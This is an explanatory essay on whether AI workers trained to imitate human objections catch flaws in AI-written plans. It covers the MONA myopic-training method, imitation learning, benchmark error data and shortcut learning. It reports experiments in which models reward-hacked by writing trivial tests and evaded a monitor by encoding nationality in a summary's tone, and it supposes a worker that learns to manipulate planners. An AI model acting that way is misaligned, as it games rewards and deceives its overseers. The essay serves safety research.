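# Do AI workers trained on human objections find the flaws in AI-written plans?

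## What does it mean to train an AI worker on human objections?

Many AI systems divide a large job between a planner and a worker. The planner, a person or another AI system, writes a plan made up of subgoals. The worker is an AI system that carries out one of those subgoals. A worker that does whatever it is told will also carry out the bad parts of a plan, so its developers may want it to object first. An objection (or pushback) is a message telling the planner to change or drop a plan or subgoal, and why. One way to build such a worker is to train a model to reproduce the objections that human experts made to earlier plans.

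The planner first writes the whole plan, then the worker sees it with one subgoal marked as its own. Before acting, the worker either accepts the subgoal or writes an objection. If the worker objects, the planner revises the plan or overrules the objection, and the work continues, often with other workers doing it. The objection may well influence this later work, even though it lies outside the worker's own step, and much of the difficulty in training comes from that influence.

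Take a plan to move a company's customer database to a new server:

1. Take the customer website offline, so that nobody can change a record.
2. Set up the new server.
3. Copy all customer records to the new server.
4. Delete the old copy.
5. Check the new copy for missing or damaged records.
6. Connect the website to the new server and bring it back online.

The plan has a flaw because no step makes a backup. If the copying in step 3 loses records, step 5 will reveal the loss when there is nothing left to restore them from. A flaw is a property that makes a plan fail or do harm if someone carries it out, whether or not anyone noticed it.

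Suppose the worker receives step 4. A useful objection would be: "Don't delete the old copy yet. Nobody checks the new one until step 5, and if step 3 dropped records we can't get them back. Swap steps 4 and 5." The planner can act on that at once. A vague objection would be: "Deleting customer data is risky, please reconsider." That is true, but it is equally true of the repaired plan, where the deletion comes after the check, so the planner doesn't learn what to fix. A mistaken objection would be: "Drop step 1. Copying only reads the records, so the website can stay up." This sounds competent, but following it would make the plan worse. If a customer corrects her address after step 3 has copied her record, the correction exists only in the old copy, which step 4 deletes.

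### Rewarding an objection by what happens next

A developer could let the worker try out objections and reward it whenever the migration ends well. This is an outcome-based reward, a training signal that depends on how things turn out after the worker objects. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, can use this signal directly. The method is attractive because nobody has to know in advance which objections are good.

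Training strengthens any wording that leads to a high score, however it does so. Suppose the score is high when step 5 reports no errors. An objection that persuades the planner to check before deleting may raise the score, because the workers can then repair a bad copy. An objection that persuades the planner to replace the full comparison in step 5 with a quick count of the records may also raise it, because a quick count finds fewer errors. A worker that learns to make the second kind of objection has learned to steer what happens after its own step, and its objections might look like sensible advice on saving time to a busy planner.

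Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call the general problem multi-step reward hacking: an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy in which at least two steps were necessary and neither was enough alone. Their remedy is a form of short-horizon, or myopic, training, and it starts from what ordinary reinforcement learning adds up. At step i, in situation sᵢ, an ordinary agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

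r(sᵢ, a) + E[ γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

Here r is the reward for a single step, γ is a factor that discounts later rewards, and E stands for the average over what may happen. The bracket is where the steering comes from, because an action that earns nothing now can still win by setting up rewards later. Purely myopic training deletes the bracket. That alone would leave a worker with no reason to prefer the useful objection to the vague one, since the benefit of either comes later. So MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, puts a different term in its place:

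r(sᵢ, a) + A(sᵢ, a)

A is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. For the database worker, the overseer could be a senior engineer who reads the plan and the objection and rates how much the objection would help. She can think ahead to step 6, ask colleagues, or spend a week on research, but she is not allowed to wait for the migration to finish and rate the objection by the result. The signal still accounts for later steps, but only as far as she can foresee them, so the worker earns nothing extra for a route to success that she would not have recognised as an improvement.

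Farquhar and colleagues also prove a small theorem about incentives. They say an agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. An ordinary agent has such an incentive over every later situation and reward in the task, while a MONA agent has it only over the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval. Because approval is included, a worker trained on objections can still gain by writing what impresses the engineer, whether or not it is right. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They bet that people can catch a trick within one step more easily than a trick spread over several.

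Their experiments support the theorem in small settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests measured whether they were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model gradually shifted to writing correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them but failed the researchers' hidden tests. When trained with MONA on the same rewards, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.

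In a second experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on each from its summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent's score stayed near the best possible without using nationality.

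Rewarding an objection by the final result could teach a worker to manipulate the planner, even if the worker writes only that objection and takes no later step. Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in a variant of the loan experiment. They trained only the summarising step, had a frozen model make the decision, and used the quality of that decision as the approval. The hacking returned, as the summariser learned to word its summaries so that the frozen model responded to nationality without the summaries mentioning it. A planner who reads objections could be influenced in the same way.

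None of these experiments involved a worker objecting to a plan. The language-model tasks had only two steps each, and in the programming task the researchers had to tell the model it was a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. The mechanism needs only an early action that affects how a later one scores, so it should carry over to objections, but how often it would appear in real planning work is unknown.

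### Copying the objections instead

MONA needs an overseer, or a stand-in for one, to score each new objection the worker tries. Imitation learning doesn't need these scores. It uses stored records of human reviews, each of which pairs a plan and the subgoal in question with the objection a reviewer wrote. An imitator is a model that learns from these pairs to produce the objection a human reviewer would have written.

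Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend this kind of training against several arguments that it could lead to human extinction. The procedure that Cohen and Hutter describe is simple. The trainer feeds the network a context from the past, looks at the probability it gives to what the human actually did there, and adjusts the network's parameters to raise that probability. For N records, with plan xᵢ, recorded objection oᵢ and parameters θ, training lowers the loss

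L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(oᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

The loss is minus the average log-probability that the model gives the recorded objection, given the plan. If the model gives a recorded objection a probability of one half, that record adds about 0.69 to the sum before averaging (with natural logarithms). At a probability of one in a hundred it adds about 4.6, so the records with the lowest probabilities influence training most. A language model writes an objection piece by piece, and the log-probability of the objection is the sum of the log-probabilities of its pieces. Where a reviewer let a plan pass, the recorded text is "no objection". The training data must include these records too, or the model will learn to object to everything.

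The formula has no term for what happened after the objection, so the worker gains nothing by steering the migration, provided nobody picks the records by how the plans turned out. It also has no term for the flaw itself, so training makes the imitator more likely to repeat any errors a reviewer made, such as overlooking the order of steps 4 and 5 or wrongly objecting to step 1. An imitator may even match the reviewers closely by relying on surface cues, such as rushed wording, that went with flaws in the records but do not make a plan bad.

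Training a worker only to imitate human objections also limits its ability. *MONA* contains a proof that, if the approval term equals the value an expert would get by continuing from that point, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a one-step improvement on the expert, compared with a "0-step" improvement for imitation. For example, an engineer can often recognise a better objection than the one she would have written, but a model that only copies what she wrote doesn't benefit from that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly argues that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the ability of the people it imitates, though it counts it as a safety advantage that such a model aims only at outputs safe humans would produce. That trade looks reasonable for a worker whose main duty is to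 stop bad plans, at least as long as the human reviewers would have caught the flaw.

### Is a copy of a far-sighted reviewer still short-sighted?

Whoever wrote the useful objection to step 4 looked ahead and imagined a faulty copy, a check that comes too late and records that nobody can restore. A model that reliably produces such objections has to reproduce some of that foresight, or something that passes for it. In *MONA*, the blog post that accompanies the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare this kind of planning to how a model that predicts one word at a time can still write a full paragraph, by imitating patterns that planning beings created. The dispute is over what else the model learns along with those patterns.

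One worry comes from a 2019 argument by David Krueger. As Cohen and Hutter restate it, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", and a learning system that favours simple explanations may settle on the simpler one. In the database example, the records might fit "write whatever makes the migration succeed" about as well as "write what this reviewer would write". Both lead to the same text wherever the reviewer was right and plain-spoken, but they could lead to different text on a new plan. A worker that had learned the first would be pursuing a result well beyond its own step, although nobody had ever rewarded it for such a result.

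Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to fit all of its data. Even very careful human work is easy to tell from optimal work, and a model that behaved like a person in most contexts and like an ideal planner in a few would be odd and cumbersome. They doubt that anyone could keep the difference from showing by building a dataset of only optimal actions, because people generally cannot tell which actions are optimal.

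The reply is strong against the danger it addresses, an imitator that seizes control of the world, because no reviewer has ever behaved remotely like that. It is weaker against small departures, such as a worker that slants its objections slightly to get its way with a planner. That worker would be hard to tell from a human reviewer, because human reviewers do this too, and an imitator could pick up the habit by copying them well. Both sides argue from what a learning system ought to find simple, and neither offers an experiment with objections. It seems safe to say only that the training is short-sighted, because the recorded objection existed before the model wrote anything and nothing a planner does later can change the loss. It remains open whether the trained worker is short-sighted in how it arrives at its objections.

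Even a faithful, short-sighted copy has learned from a particular set of plans. Most of the plans in the records came from colleagues whose habits and usual mistakes the reviewers knew. The worker may instead receive its subgoals from an AI system, or from a person whose work no reviewer ever saw. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model trained on and those it meets in use, and it affects the plans the worker has to judge. Would a worker that learned from objections to colleagues' plans still find the flaw if an unfamiliar planner proposed deleting a database before checking its copy?

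## What changes when an AI or an unfamiliar human writes the plan?

An AI planner can make the same mistake as a colleague, such as deleting a database before checking its copy. But a new planner may also make different mistakes, or write about familiar ones in a different style, and either could make the flaws harder for the worker to find. The people who review the plans may also respond differently to an AI system than to a colleague. This doesn't affect a worker that learned from old records, but it matters once developers collect new ones.

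The training loss helps to distinguish these changes. The imitator learns p(o | x), the probability of an objection given a plan, only from the plans in the records. New flaws and new writing styles change which plans x the worker meets. The old reviewers might have handled those plans well, but the worker has few examples of this. A change in the reviewers' habits alters p(o | x) itself, because reviewers would now object differently to the same plan. Adding reviews of AI-written plans to the records makes such plans more familiar to the worker, but it also brings in any new habits the reviewers have picked up.

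### Mistakes that AI planners make

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an arrangement close to the planner and worker described above. A language model writes a plan and hands its steps to four specialised agents, for code, mathematics, web search and common sense. Each step lists the inputs it needs and the outputs it produces, and links carry the output of one step to the input of another. In a supplementary test, three planner models each wrote plans for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans, plus 16 in a format the system couldn't read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini only 5. These flaws were natural, meaning that nobody had asked the planners to make them. When He and colleagues inspected the faulty plans by hand, they mostly found wrong links and mismatched inputs and outputs, while the overall logic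 was usually sound.

In the database migration, for example, a link might feed the old copy into step 5 instead of the new one. The step's description would still read "check the new copy for missing or damaged records", but the step would compare the old copy with itself and find no errors. Plans that colleagues write in ordinary prose don't have these links, so old review records may contain few objections to this kind of mistake. A worker that reads only the step descriptions would miss it.

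He and colleagues also tried to repair the 51 faulty plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, simulated a user giving feedback on either the whole plan or one selected part. Feedback on the whole plan led to a correct answer for 61.5% of the plans for arithmetic problems, but for a third or fewer in each of the other three groups of questions. Feedback on a selected part repaired almost none of the plans. He and colleagues attribute this partly to the quality of the simulated feedback, since the model had to both find the faulty part and propose a repair, and partly to flaws that were often spread across the plan. Such flaws are a problem for a worker with a single subgoal, because an objection to step 4 won't fix wrong inputs in steps 3, 5 and 6, though it could still stop the deletion.

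The drop from 51 faulty plans to 5 is mostly good news, but it means a test of the worker needs many more plans to include enough flawed ones. The flaws that remain in a stronger planner's work may also be harder to detect.

AI-written plans for harder problems still contain plenty of flaws. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 467 problems such as drawing up staff rotas, allocating materials and planning routes. Each problem included all the information needed and came with a checklist, which another language model used to judge the plan. The best performer, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, satisfied 92.35% of the checks on average, but only 63.17% of its plans passed every check. If every plan counts equally, its failed plans still met almost four fifths of their checks on average. A reviewer who judges such a plan by general impression could easily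 approve it.

Zhao and colleagues then sorted the failed plans of 11 models by their main error, leaving out refusals and blank answers. Wrong calculations or assignments, a group that also includes timing and logic mistakes, accounted for 60.9% to 83.5% of the failures, depending on the model. Omitted constraints made up 4.2% to 19.9%. Errors in tracking the state of the plan, such as relying on a resource that an earlier step had used up, made up another 5.3% to 11.3%. Most of the rest were format errors and missing explanations.

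These are shares of failures, so a small share can still mean many flawed plans. Omitted constraints were 15.1% of GPT-5.4's failures and only 4.2% of those of Qwen3-32B, a much weaker model. But Qwen3-32B failed almost every problem. Ignoring refusals and blank answers, an omitted constraint was the main error in about 4 in 100 of its plans, compared with 5 or 6 in 100 of GPT-5.4's. By the same rough arithmetic, a calculation error was the main error in about 83 in 100 of Qwen3-32B's plans and about 24 in 100 of GPT-5.4's. This comparison is imperfect because each failed plan could have only one main error, so a calculation error may have hidden an omitted constraint in the same plan. Still, it suggests that the flaws left for the worker to find in a better planner's work may less often be calculation errors and more often omitted constraints.

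*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed a plan to be marked with several errors. In one part of the test, 12 models received 1,109 tasks, each with a set of tools, and had to write a complete plan before acting. A language model then judged whether each plan contained any of six types of error. The table shows the share of plans with each type and an invented example of it from the database migration.

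| Error | Possible example | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | The plan moves the supplier database | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.3–7.8% |
| Incomplete plan | No step reconnects the website | 2.9% | 33.5% | 2.9–47.9% |
| Broken constraint | The website goes offline on a weekday, against instructions | 16.4% | 43.7% | 16.4–50.0% |
| Logic error | The deletion comes before the check | 6.3% | 36.4% | 6.3–45.1% |
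| Misused tool | The plan uses a tool that copies table layouts to copy records | 2.3% | 15.2% | 2.3–25.6% |
| Invented fact | The plan relies on a nightly backup that doesn't exist | 3.8% | 9.3% | 2.7–32.8% |

Broken constraints were the most common error for GPT-5 here, whereas wrong calculations dominated in *PlanningBench*. The counts differ partly because Zhao and colleagues grouped logical mistakes with calculation errors, and partly because many of their tasks depended on numbers. It would be a mistake to train the worker as if either count were typical of AI errors.

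Even a single model's pattern of errors changes with its working conditions. Sun and colleagues also tested step-by-step planning, where the model sees the results of earlier steps before it chooses the next one. There, GPT-5 made logic errors in 16.3% of cases, more than twice as often as when it wrote whole plans, but broke constraints in only 5.9%. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools to the whole-plan tasks, GPT-5's share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. So extending the planner's list of tools could expose the worker to a distribution shift, even with the same planner.

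Some tasks were impossible, and the right response was to decline. When the researchers had removed a tool that the task required, GPT-5 declined 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%. A worker that receives a subgoal from a plan for an impossible task needs to object to attempting the task at all, because suggesting a better order of steps would not make the plan work.

The language of the request also matters. In *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures*, Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system's plans for tasks it completed when the request was in English but failed when it was in another language. They examined 80 failures in six languages with little training data, including Igbo, Yoruba and Swahili. The failed plans had lost or distorted one of five things from the request: the person or object it was about, the source to use,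 the time period, the operation to perform or the format of the answer. A language model then sorted failures across all the languages in the study, and these errors made up a larger share of failures in languages with less available text.

Pahuja and colleagues define such an error as one that would make the plan fail to satisfy the request even if everyone carried it out correctly. Suppose a manager asks for the records of last year's customers, and the plan moves the records of all customers. Every step may be sensible and in the right order. A worker that sees the plan but not the manager's request cannot find the flaw, however well it has learned to read plans.

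None of these counts includes plans that people wrote for the same tasks. When a person draws up a rota for forty nurses, most of the failures may also come from wrong assignments, and human colleagues leave out constraints too. The counts give a fair idea of which flaws a worker should look for in AI-written plans, but without that comparison they can't establish that old review records lacked examples of those flaws.

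### Direct comparisons with people

Research proposals are a kind of plan, and *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, published in 2025, tested them by having people carry them out. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea written by either an expert or a language model. The researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper about the results, which other experts scored without knowing where the idea came from. Experts had also scored the ideas before anyone tried them. The AI-written ideas scored higher at first, but their scores then fell significantly more than those of the human-written ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the advantage disappeared.

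The experts who read the ideas on paper apparently rated the AI-written ones more generously than the results justified, so an AI trained on records of those first reviews would have learned to be too generous as well. But the evidence is about scores, and a lower score doesn't identify the flaw that a good objection would have named. Research ideas also leave more undecided than a six-step migration plan does, and the people who carry them out can make a weak idea succeed or a good one fail.

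There is more evidence about the kinds of flaw from code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java code. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it had more unused parts, leftover debugging code and high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human-written code was more complex and had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. Leftover debugging code has no obvious counterpart in a plan, but the broader finding could carry over that humans and AIs can make different kinds of mistakes, a difference that a simple count of errors doesn't capture.

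A newer comparison makes the difference look smaller. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 code-review conversations about particular pieces of code from 300 open-source projects. Functional defects made up 54% of the defects that human reviewers pointed out in AI-written code and 43% of those in human-written code. For logical defects, the shares were 9% and 16%. The differences were statistically significant, but Zhong and colleagues rate both effects as small. These figures also cover only the defects that reviewers noticed and wrote down. If AI-written code contains logical defects that people tend to overlook, reviewers would report few of them.

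### Unfamiliar people

A plan by someone from another company or profession can differ from the plans in the training records as much as an AI system's plan does. Software engineers face a similar problem when they train a model on one project's bug history and use it to predict which files in another project contain bugs. *Cross-project defect prediction*, a 2009 study by Thomas Zimmermann and colleagues, tested 622 such transfers between projects, and only 3.4% gave accurate predictions. Choosing a project from the same field, or one with a similar development process, was not enough to make the predictions accurate.

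Those models used measurements of the code and its history, and could not read the code as a language model reads a plan. The result is a reason for caution about features that accompany flaws in one setting but not another. It doesn't show that a modern imitator would fail as often.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of people who submit work to projects they barely know. In one, Pinto and colleagues found that casual contributors were 48.98% of all contributors to popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, but made only 1.73% of the changes that entered the code. A record of accepted changes would therefore contain very little of their work. An imitator that learned from it could perform well on average while having seen hardly any plans by outsiders.

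Steinmacher and colleagues (whose work Rahman and colleagues also describe) studied contributors whose proposed changes a project had rejected. Common reasons were that someone else had already made the change, or that it didn't fit the project's direction. A reader can't find either problem by looking at the change alone. Similarly, an outsider might write an otherwise flawless plan for moving the customer database to a server that the company intends to switch off next month. The human reviewer objects because she knows about the shutdown. An AI trained to imitate her that sees only the plan and her objection can't learn where the objection came from, and might learn to associate it with something else in the text.

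Reviewers also use what they know about the author. Someone who has watched a colleague forget backups for years will look for the backup first. Other studies in the review by Rahman and colleagues suggest how much such knowledge, or a substitute for it, can matter. Marlow and colleagues found that programmers form impressions of strangers from their profiles and past activity, and Terrell and colleagues found that acceptance rates varied with a contributor's status and with whether others could identify the contributor's gender. Some of the objections in the records may therefore reflect who the planner was as well as the plan itself. When the planner is unfamiliar, objections that depended on acquaintance don't help the worker, and any prejudice it learned from the records could do harm.

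### The writing around a flaw

The same flaw can appear in plans that look very different. A tired colleague who forgets the backup may also make many spelling mistakes, whereas an AI system can forget it in tidy, confident prose. Rahman and colleagues describe AI-written code changes that come with a polished description and generated tests, yet reviewers are still unsure about unusual cases and about who will maintain the code. Reviewers used to infer effort and understanding from the work itself, and that inference is less reliable when an AI wrote it.

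The wording of an AI-written plan also depends on instructions that have little to do with its quality. The planner in the study by He and colleagues had to write each step as a structured record with named inputs and outputs, and its prompt prohibited any step from mentioning another. A colleague writing about the migration would probably put "once the check has passed" in the step that deletes the old copy. The planner would have to show that dependence through a list of earlier steps and a set of links. To a worker that learned from human plans, a sound plan in this format could look as if its author had not thought about the order at all. Someone could also rewrite the prompt and change the style again without adding or removing any flaws.

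No study described here has measured the change in style separately, by comparing human-written and AI-written plans that contain the same flaws, so it is unclear how much of the shift is in the wording. A change in wording is still plausible, because developers choose the format of an AI planner's output to suit the software that reads it, and most human colleagues have never had to write that way.

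### How people review AI-written work

AI agents and people now submit code changes to the same projects, and the comments are public, so it is possible to compare how reviewers treat the two. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,616 changes by AI agents and 5,574 by people in the same GitHub projects. Human reviewers commented on about 30% of the changes in each group. But commands that steer an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, made up 25.92% of the human comments on AI-written changes and 1.63% of those on human-written changes.

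Part of that gap comes from how Duma and colleagues counted the comments. They sorted them with text patterns, which identified a steering command by an agent's name and a verb such as "fix", "run" or "update". The patterns agreed with a manual check in 96.5% of 800 comments. But a reviewer who tells a colleague to fix a failing check is making the same demand, and the patterns would count that comment as ordinary human review, along with detailed criticism and remarks such as "thanks". Reviewers do often give orders to agents, but the figures don't measure how much criticism those orders have replaced. Duma and colleagues also did not control for the size or complexity of the changes, so the AI agents may simply have submitted different work.

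Zhong and colleagues used a language model to sort comments by content, regardless of who received them. Its labels agreed closely with those one of them had assigned by hand. When people reviewed AI-written code, 32.6% of their comments made a suggestion without identifying a weakness or asking a question, compared with 11.7% for human-written code. Questions and other comments aimed at understanding the code made up 31% of comments on human-written code and 17% on AI-written code. In the database example, the reviewer would be more likely to write "swap steps 4 and 5" and less likely to ask why the deletion comes before the check if an AI had written the plan. So what reviewers write does seem to change, not only whom they address.

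Reviewers also exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when the code was AI-written. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so this is about one extra round in every five conversations. The increase probably doesn't reflect deeper criticism. In one long exchange that Zhong and colleagues quote, an AI agent offered to move some of its changes into a separate proposal, and the reviewer later had to ask where the proposal was. The agent replied that it was unable to create one. An AI worker trained on such conversations would learn a lot about managing unreliable assistants, which is a different skill from finding flaws.

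Comments on AI-written code also led less directly to a repair. Of the conversations about human-written code, 47.6% ended in a related change without any further exchange between the reviewer and an AI agent, compared with 17.5% for AI-written code. This is partly because an AI author tends to answer before the matter is settled. A missing repair doesn't prove that the comment was wrong, but it makes records of these reviews harder to use, since a trainer can't assume that the next version of the code confirms the objection.

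The best evidence about plans, as opposed to code, comes from the main experiment by He and colleagues. Thirteen people from an industrial research lab received AI-generated plans, some with errors, and had to revise each plan until it produced the right answer. They wrote 178 messages to the planner, and 169 of these were commands, such as an instruction to split a step in two. Only nine described a problem, mostly after something had gone wrong. He and colleagues also observed that participants checked results carefully at first but began to accept plausible-looking output without checking as they tired.

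That agrees with the evidence from code, although the experiment was small and included no human-written plans for comparison. The participants' task was also to fix the plan, and they had a tool that carries out instructions, so most people in their position would give instructions. A reviewer deciding whether a migration can go ahead might explain herself more fully, even to an AI system.

### What newer records would teach the worker

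A developer who wants the worker to handle AI-written plans will look for human reviews of such plans. If reviewers treat plans as they treat code, many of these reviews will contain a command where older ones contained a reason. The change would make sense, because a reviewer has to convince a colleague, who may then remember why, for example, a check comes before a deletion. An AI planner will usually make the edit without an argument, so the reviewer leaves out the reason. In a survey of 239 software practitioners in 31 countries by Rahman and colleagues, some respondents likewise said they mentored contributors differently when they couldn't see a person taking responsibility for AI-written work.

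The objection "swap steps 4 and 5" doesn't mention the risk of losing records, so a model trained to imitate it has to work out the connection itself or do without it. The planner needs the reasons too. Without them, "swap steps 4 and 5" and "drop step 1" look equally authoritative, and the planner can't tell that the second would lose customers' corrections. A senior engineer can perhaps give orders without reasons because the team knows her record, but the AI worker has no such standing and may have to address a human planner who expects an explanation.

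The developer could keep only the comments that give a reason. Based on figures from Zhong and colleagues, that would remove at least the third or so of human comments on AI-written code that only make a suggestion. Reviewers may also explain themselves mainly when a flaw is complicated or when an AI agent has failed to follow an instruction, so the remaining comments could include too few of the simple and common flaws.

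Silence is even harder to interpret. A developer looking for examples of work without objections would most obviously use work that nobody commented on. Duma and colleagues found that 61.38% of 33,596 AI-written changes in popular projects had no recorded review. Some maintainers may have read a change, found it sound and approved it without comment, while others never opened it. Rahman and colleagues report that reviewers may put off AI-written changes, or pass them to somebody else, when no person seems answerable for them. If a developer labelled all such cases "no objection", the worker would learn to accept plans that nobody had read. Human-written changes carry the same risk. In the projects that had both kinds of change, 34.52% of the human-written ones had no recorded review, compared with 28.92% of the AI-written ones.

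Newer records may include objections written by AI rather than humans. Of the AI-written changes in those shared projects that received any review, 57.63% had only AI reviewers. Duma and colleagues also had to remove more than 1,100 automated comments that appeared under ordinary user accounts. A developer who didn't remove such comments would train the worker partly on other AI systems' objections, which would reflect any blind spots those systems have.

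Old records, then, tend to give fuller reasons in comments on colleagues' plans, while new ones contain AI-written plans with thinner comments. Training on both seems reasonable, but it also lets the imitator learn to match its phrasing to the author. If it can detect from a plan's style whether a person or an AI wrote it, it can lower its loss by phrasing comments as questions to people and as orders to AI systems, whether or not it has found a flaw in the plan.

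## Why can copying objections succeed without detecting flaws?

The imitation loss is the same whether a model predicts an objection by tracing the order of the steps or by noticing signs that the author was in a hurry. Two models can therefore write the same objection to the same plan for different reasons. To tell them apart, someone has to change the plan and see whether the objection goes away.

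Suppose the migration plan that deletes the old copy before checking the new one was also written in a rush, with clipped sentences and a typo in step 3. The imitator objects to step 4, the deletion. One edit swaps steps 4 and 5 without changing the prose, and another tidies the prose without changing the order. Each edited plan forms a counterfactual pair with the original, from which it differs in only one property. An imitator that detects the flaw drops its objection to the reordered plan but still objects to the tidied one, which would still lose the records. An imitator that relies on sloppy writing as a cue does the reverse.

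Whether an imitator is a flaw detector or a cue copier doesn't depend on how its objection sounds. A cue copier can write "don't delete the old copy yet, nobody checks the new one until step 5" because those words often followed rushed prose about databases in the records. The same imitator can also be a flaw detector for the order of steps and a cue copier for missing backups.

An imitator might also respond to both the wrong order and the rushed wording. If it objects only when it finds both, either edit alone removes the objection. If it objects when it finds either one, it takes both edits to remove the objection.

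### A thousand recorded plans

In a hypothetical set of records covering 1,000 plans, 200 plans delete before checking, and the reviewers objected to exactly those 200. Rushed wording appears in 180 of the flawed plans and 40 of the 800 sound ones. An imitator that objects only to rushed wording would agree with the reviewers on 180 flawed plans and 760 sound ones, or 94% of all plans.

A second imitator tries to work out whether the check comes before the deletion. It happens to have the same error rates as the first, missing the problem in 20 flawed plans and reporting a problem in 40 sound ones, so it also scores 94%. If both imitators give well-calibrated probabilities, their losses are also equal, at about 0.20 per plan, counting only whether the reviewer objected and not the wording. Testing them on held-out records doesn't distinguish them either, because those records have the same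 pattern.

Now suppose a new planner replaces the old one. It still makes the ordering mistake in 20% of its plans, but it writes rushed prose in only 5% of them, at the same rate in plans with and without the mistake. The table also includes a worker that never objects and the mixture that needs both signs.

| The worker objects when it finds | Correct on the records | Correct on 1,000 new plans | Objections to 200 flawed new plans | Objections to 800 sound new plans |
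|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (never objects) | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Rushed wording | 94% | 77% | 10 | 40 |
| The wrong order | 94% | 94% | 180 | 40 |
| Both | 96% | 81% | 9 | 2 |

The cue copier is now worse than a worker that never objects, but its false-objection rate hasn't changed. A team that judged the worker by its false objections would still count 40 in every 1,000 plans and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

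The mixture may be the more worrying case. Its row assumes that the check and the cue go wrong independently, both within the flawed plans and within the sound ones. Under that assumption, objecting only when both signs are present is the most accurate way to combine them on the records, and a model that uses both can reach about half the loss of a model that uses one. Training would therefore push an imitator to add the cue to a check that already works, unless the check were perfect. With the new planner, this imitator still traces the order of the steps, but it accepts 191 of the 200 flawed plans because nearly all of them lack rushed wording or pass the check.

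### Why more records of the same kind may not help

In these records, 20 flawed plans have careful wording and 40 sound plans have rushed wording, so judging plans by the cue would misclassify 60 of them. A million records with the same pattern would contain 60,000 such plans, but these would still have only 6% of the weight in the average that training minimises.

Extra records may still help. If the imitator checks the order badly because it has seen too few examples, 60,000 exceptions to the cue might teach it to check better. But as long as its check remains imperfect, using the cue still lowers the loss. And if every flawed plan and no sound one had rushed wording, no number of records could distinguish the rule of checking the order from the rule of objecting to rushed wording.

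The loss also doesn't determine how the model behaves on plans unlike any in the records. If the reviewers only saw plans in ordinary prose, two imitators with identical losses could give opposite verdicts on every plan written as a structured list of inputs and outputs. A model's verdicts on such plans depend on its design, its earlier training and which rule was easier for it to learn.

In the example, only the plans changed, so a worker that checks the order keeps its 94%. But suppose the company buys a system that keeps deleted records for thirty days. Reviewers might then accept a plan they would have stopped a month earlier, and a worker that correctly detects the wrong order would make 180 objections that reviewers no longer want. The worker would need new reviews to correct this, rather than a greater variety of old ones.

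### Shortcuts and brake lights

Researchers described the same problem in other kinds of machine learning well before language models wrote plans. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In the paper's simplest example, a network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the positions changed. It had learned location instead of shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the pictures gave no evidence of which one the network's makers intended.

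Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and predicted pneumonia based on how common it was there. Similarly, if one department's plans drew objections far more often than another's, an AI worker could often guess the verdict correctly from the department's template, without reading the steps. Geirhos and colleagues add that even very large datasets usually contain many such shortcuts.

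Those systems sorted images into categories. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies models that copy an expert's actions, which is closer to the worker's case. It illustrates the problem with two models trained to drive from the same human demonstrations. One model's input shows the road and the dashboard, and the other's shows only the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first model can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. It drives badly on its own in traffic because the light is an effect of braking, not a reason for it. The second model has no access to the light, so it has to learn when to brake from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

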